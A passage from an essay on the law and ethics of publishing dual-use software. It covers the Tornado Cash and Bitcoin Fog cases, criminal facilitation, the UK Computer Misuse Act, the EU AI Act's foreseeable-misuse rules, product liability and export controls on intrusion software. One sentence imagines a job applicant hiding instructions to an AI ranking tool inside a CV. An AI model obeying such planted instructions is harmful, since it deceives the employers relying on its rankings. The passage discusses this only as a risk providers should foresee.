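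The government's policy has shifted. In April 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge regulatory violations involving digital assets, including unlicensed money transmitting. Foley's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* discusses remarks made after the verdict by Matthew Galeotti, a senior department official, who said that developers of "neutral tools" who have no criminal intent should not be responsible for other people's misuse. But prosecutors asked for Storm's retrial in March 2026, so these statements do not guarantee developers immunity.

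#### Code that nobody can change

The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash itself in 2022, which made it illegal for Americans to use. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business* (2025) explains that the court did not consider the unalterable smart contracts to be "property" under the sanctions law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

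The ruling concerned the code rather than the people who wrote it, so it did not prevent Storm's trial. For developers who publish software and also run a service around it, the legal status of the code and their own liability are separate questions. Prosecutors can point to the website, the advertising and the profits even if nobody can change the underlying program. Developers also need a moral justification for giving up the keys, because they can then no longer repair faults or respond to misuse.

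#### Bitcoin Fog

In 2026 another federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed users' bitcoins. Unlike Tornado Cash, Bitcoin Fog took possession of its customers' money. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the court found that the case had a sufficient connection to Washington, where the trial took place, and that the forensic evidence linking Sterlingov to the service was sufficiently reliable. These findings don't settle what a developer must know to be guilty if their software never holds anyone's money.

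#### Supplying the means

Some criminal laws come closer to Uniacke's account. New York's offence of criminal facilitation applies to someone who believes they are probably helping a person who intends to commit a crime, and who gives that person the "means or opportunity". The help must contribute to a felony. Uniacke's wording is almost the same, but her standard also covers people who should have foreseen the crime and did not. The New York offence also requires a particular person with a criminal plan, so expecting that some strangers will misuse a download would not normally be enough.

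Britain's Computer Misuse Act applies more directly to offensive security tools. It is an offence to supply a program intending someone to use it for hacking, or "believing that it is likely" that someone will. Read literally, the second version could cover many penetration-testing tools, whose authors know that criminals use them. Guidance therefore directs prosecutors to consider whether the author made the program solely for crime, whether it is widely sold through legitimate channels, and how many people use it lawfully. These factors reduce the risk for honest testers but leave much to prosecutors' judgment.

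### Product rules: misuse the maker should have expected

The EU's AI Act of 2024 aims instead to make companies look for problems before anyone gets hurt. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The definition doesn't depend on what the maker actually foresaw, so it is close to Douglas's and Forge's standards.

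Providers of high-risk AI systems must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse, reduce them, warn customers about them and design the systems so that people can oversee them. High-risk systems include those that companies use to choose employees or banks use to assess people for loans. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even if they are based outside the EU.

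Suppose a company sells an AI program that ranks job applications, on the understanding that a recruiter will read each one. A busy recruiter might reject every application below a certain score without reading it. An applicant might hide instructions to the AI in a CV, or use a tool like Tabhand to send hundreds of applications a night. The company should expect all three, although only the applicant who hides instructions is trying to deceive the system.

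These rules fit general-purpose tools poorly, because whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider gives it. Tabhand's AI mode would normally fall outside them. If a customer adapted it to rank job applicants, the Act would treat the customer as the provider. This divides responsibility clearly, but Wolf and colleagues would object that the original developer may still be partly responsible. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models, whose providers have had to assess and reduce large-scale risks since August 2025.

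The Act originally set most of the high-risk duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

A separate EU directive on defective products, which covers software, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of personal data don't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it was defective. The directive exempts free, open-source software developed outside any commercial activity, so it would cover a company's version of Tabhand but not a volunteer's.

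### Export controls: the dispute over intrusion software

Member states carry out the controls of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is not itself a law, through their own licensing systems. Its 2013 rule on intrusion software was a response to companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. The rule covered systems for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but did not directly restrict the software itself.

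Security researchers objected that they need to share the same information to protect people. A researcher who finds a serious flaw may have to send a foreign manufacturer detailed instructions for exploiting it. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of export licences, because its staff in different countries discuss flaws constantly. The proposal would have burdened this defensive work regardless of Google's intentions.

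The American government withdrew the proposal and reopened talks with the other member states. In December 2017 the member states exempted technology exchanged to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, and they narrowed the description of the controlled systems to focus on the "command and control" of intrusion software. The United States introduced its own rule in 2022, with an exception that allows many exports without a licence. The exception doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission. "Reason to know" is much stricter than the test in *Cox*, because ignorance is not always a defence.

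The controls also don't generally apply to software that is freely available to the public. A company that sells an attack tool to one foreign customer may need a licence, while a developer who posts a similar tool online for everybody may not. The exemption is reasonable because requiring a licence to publish would restrict research and free speech. But publishing is the one form of release that the maker can't reverse, so a developer who took the licensing rules as moral advice would wrongly treat it as the safer choice.

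### Lawful but wrong, unlawful but justified

A release can be lawful and still be wrong. Suppose Tabhand's developer publishes the AI mode without asking whether abusive former partners could use it for surveillance. The developer might break none of the laws discussed here, at least where the high-risk rules don't apply, but would be negligent by Douglas's standard. Legislators have reasons not to punish such a release, even when it is a bad decision. What a defendant knew has to be provable in court, and broad liability might frighten careful volunteers into publishing nothing.

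People can also be justified in publishing tools that are illegal or might be. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad. US export rules then treated strong encryption as a weapon, and the government investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in 1996 without charges. It later relaxed the rules, but PGP had been just as valuable to dissidents and ordinary users before then. Likewise, a developer who helps people get around censorship may break the law of the country that censors them, but complying would mean abandoning the people who most need the tool.

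This doesn't permit developers to ignore any law they dislike. Developers tend to overrate their own tools, and a law can require all of them to adopt a safeguard that would achieve little if only one did, such as the speed limit on all five libraries. Breaking the law can also expose volunteers and users to risks they never agreed to. The case for breaking it is strongest when the tool protects people's basic rights, the law itself threatens those rights, and the developer has taken every precaution that doesn't undermine that protection.

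Courts in different countries may also judge the same software differently. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev, another Tornado Cash founder, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison, while the New York jury could not agree on that charge against Storm. The two men's roles, the evidence against them and the legal standards all differed. Dutch criminal law counts knowingly accepting a considerable chance of a result as a form of intent, which is closer to what American lawyers call recklessness. Even if Judge Failla acquits Storm because prosecutors did not prove an agreement, people can reasonably ask whether he should have kept promoting the service after he learned where the Ronin money had gone.
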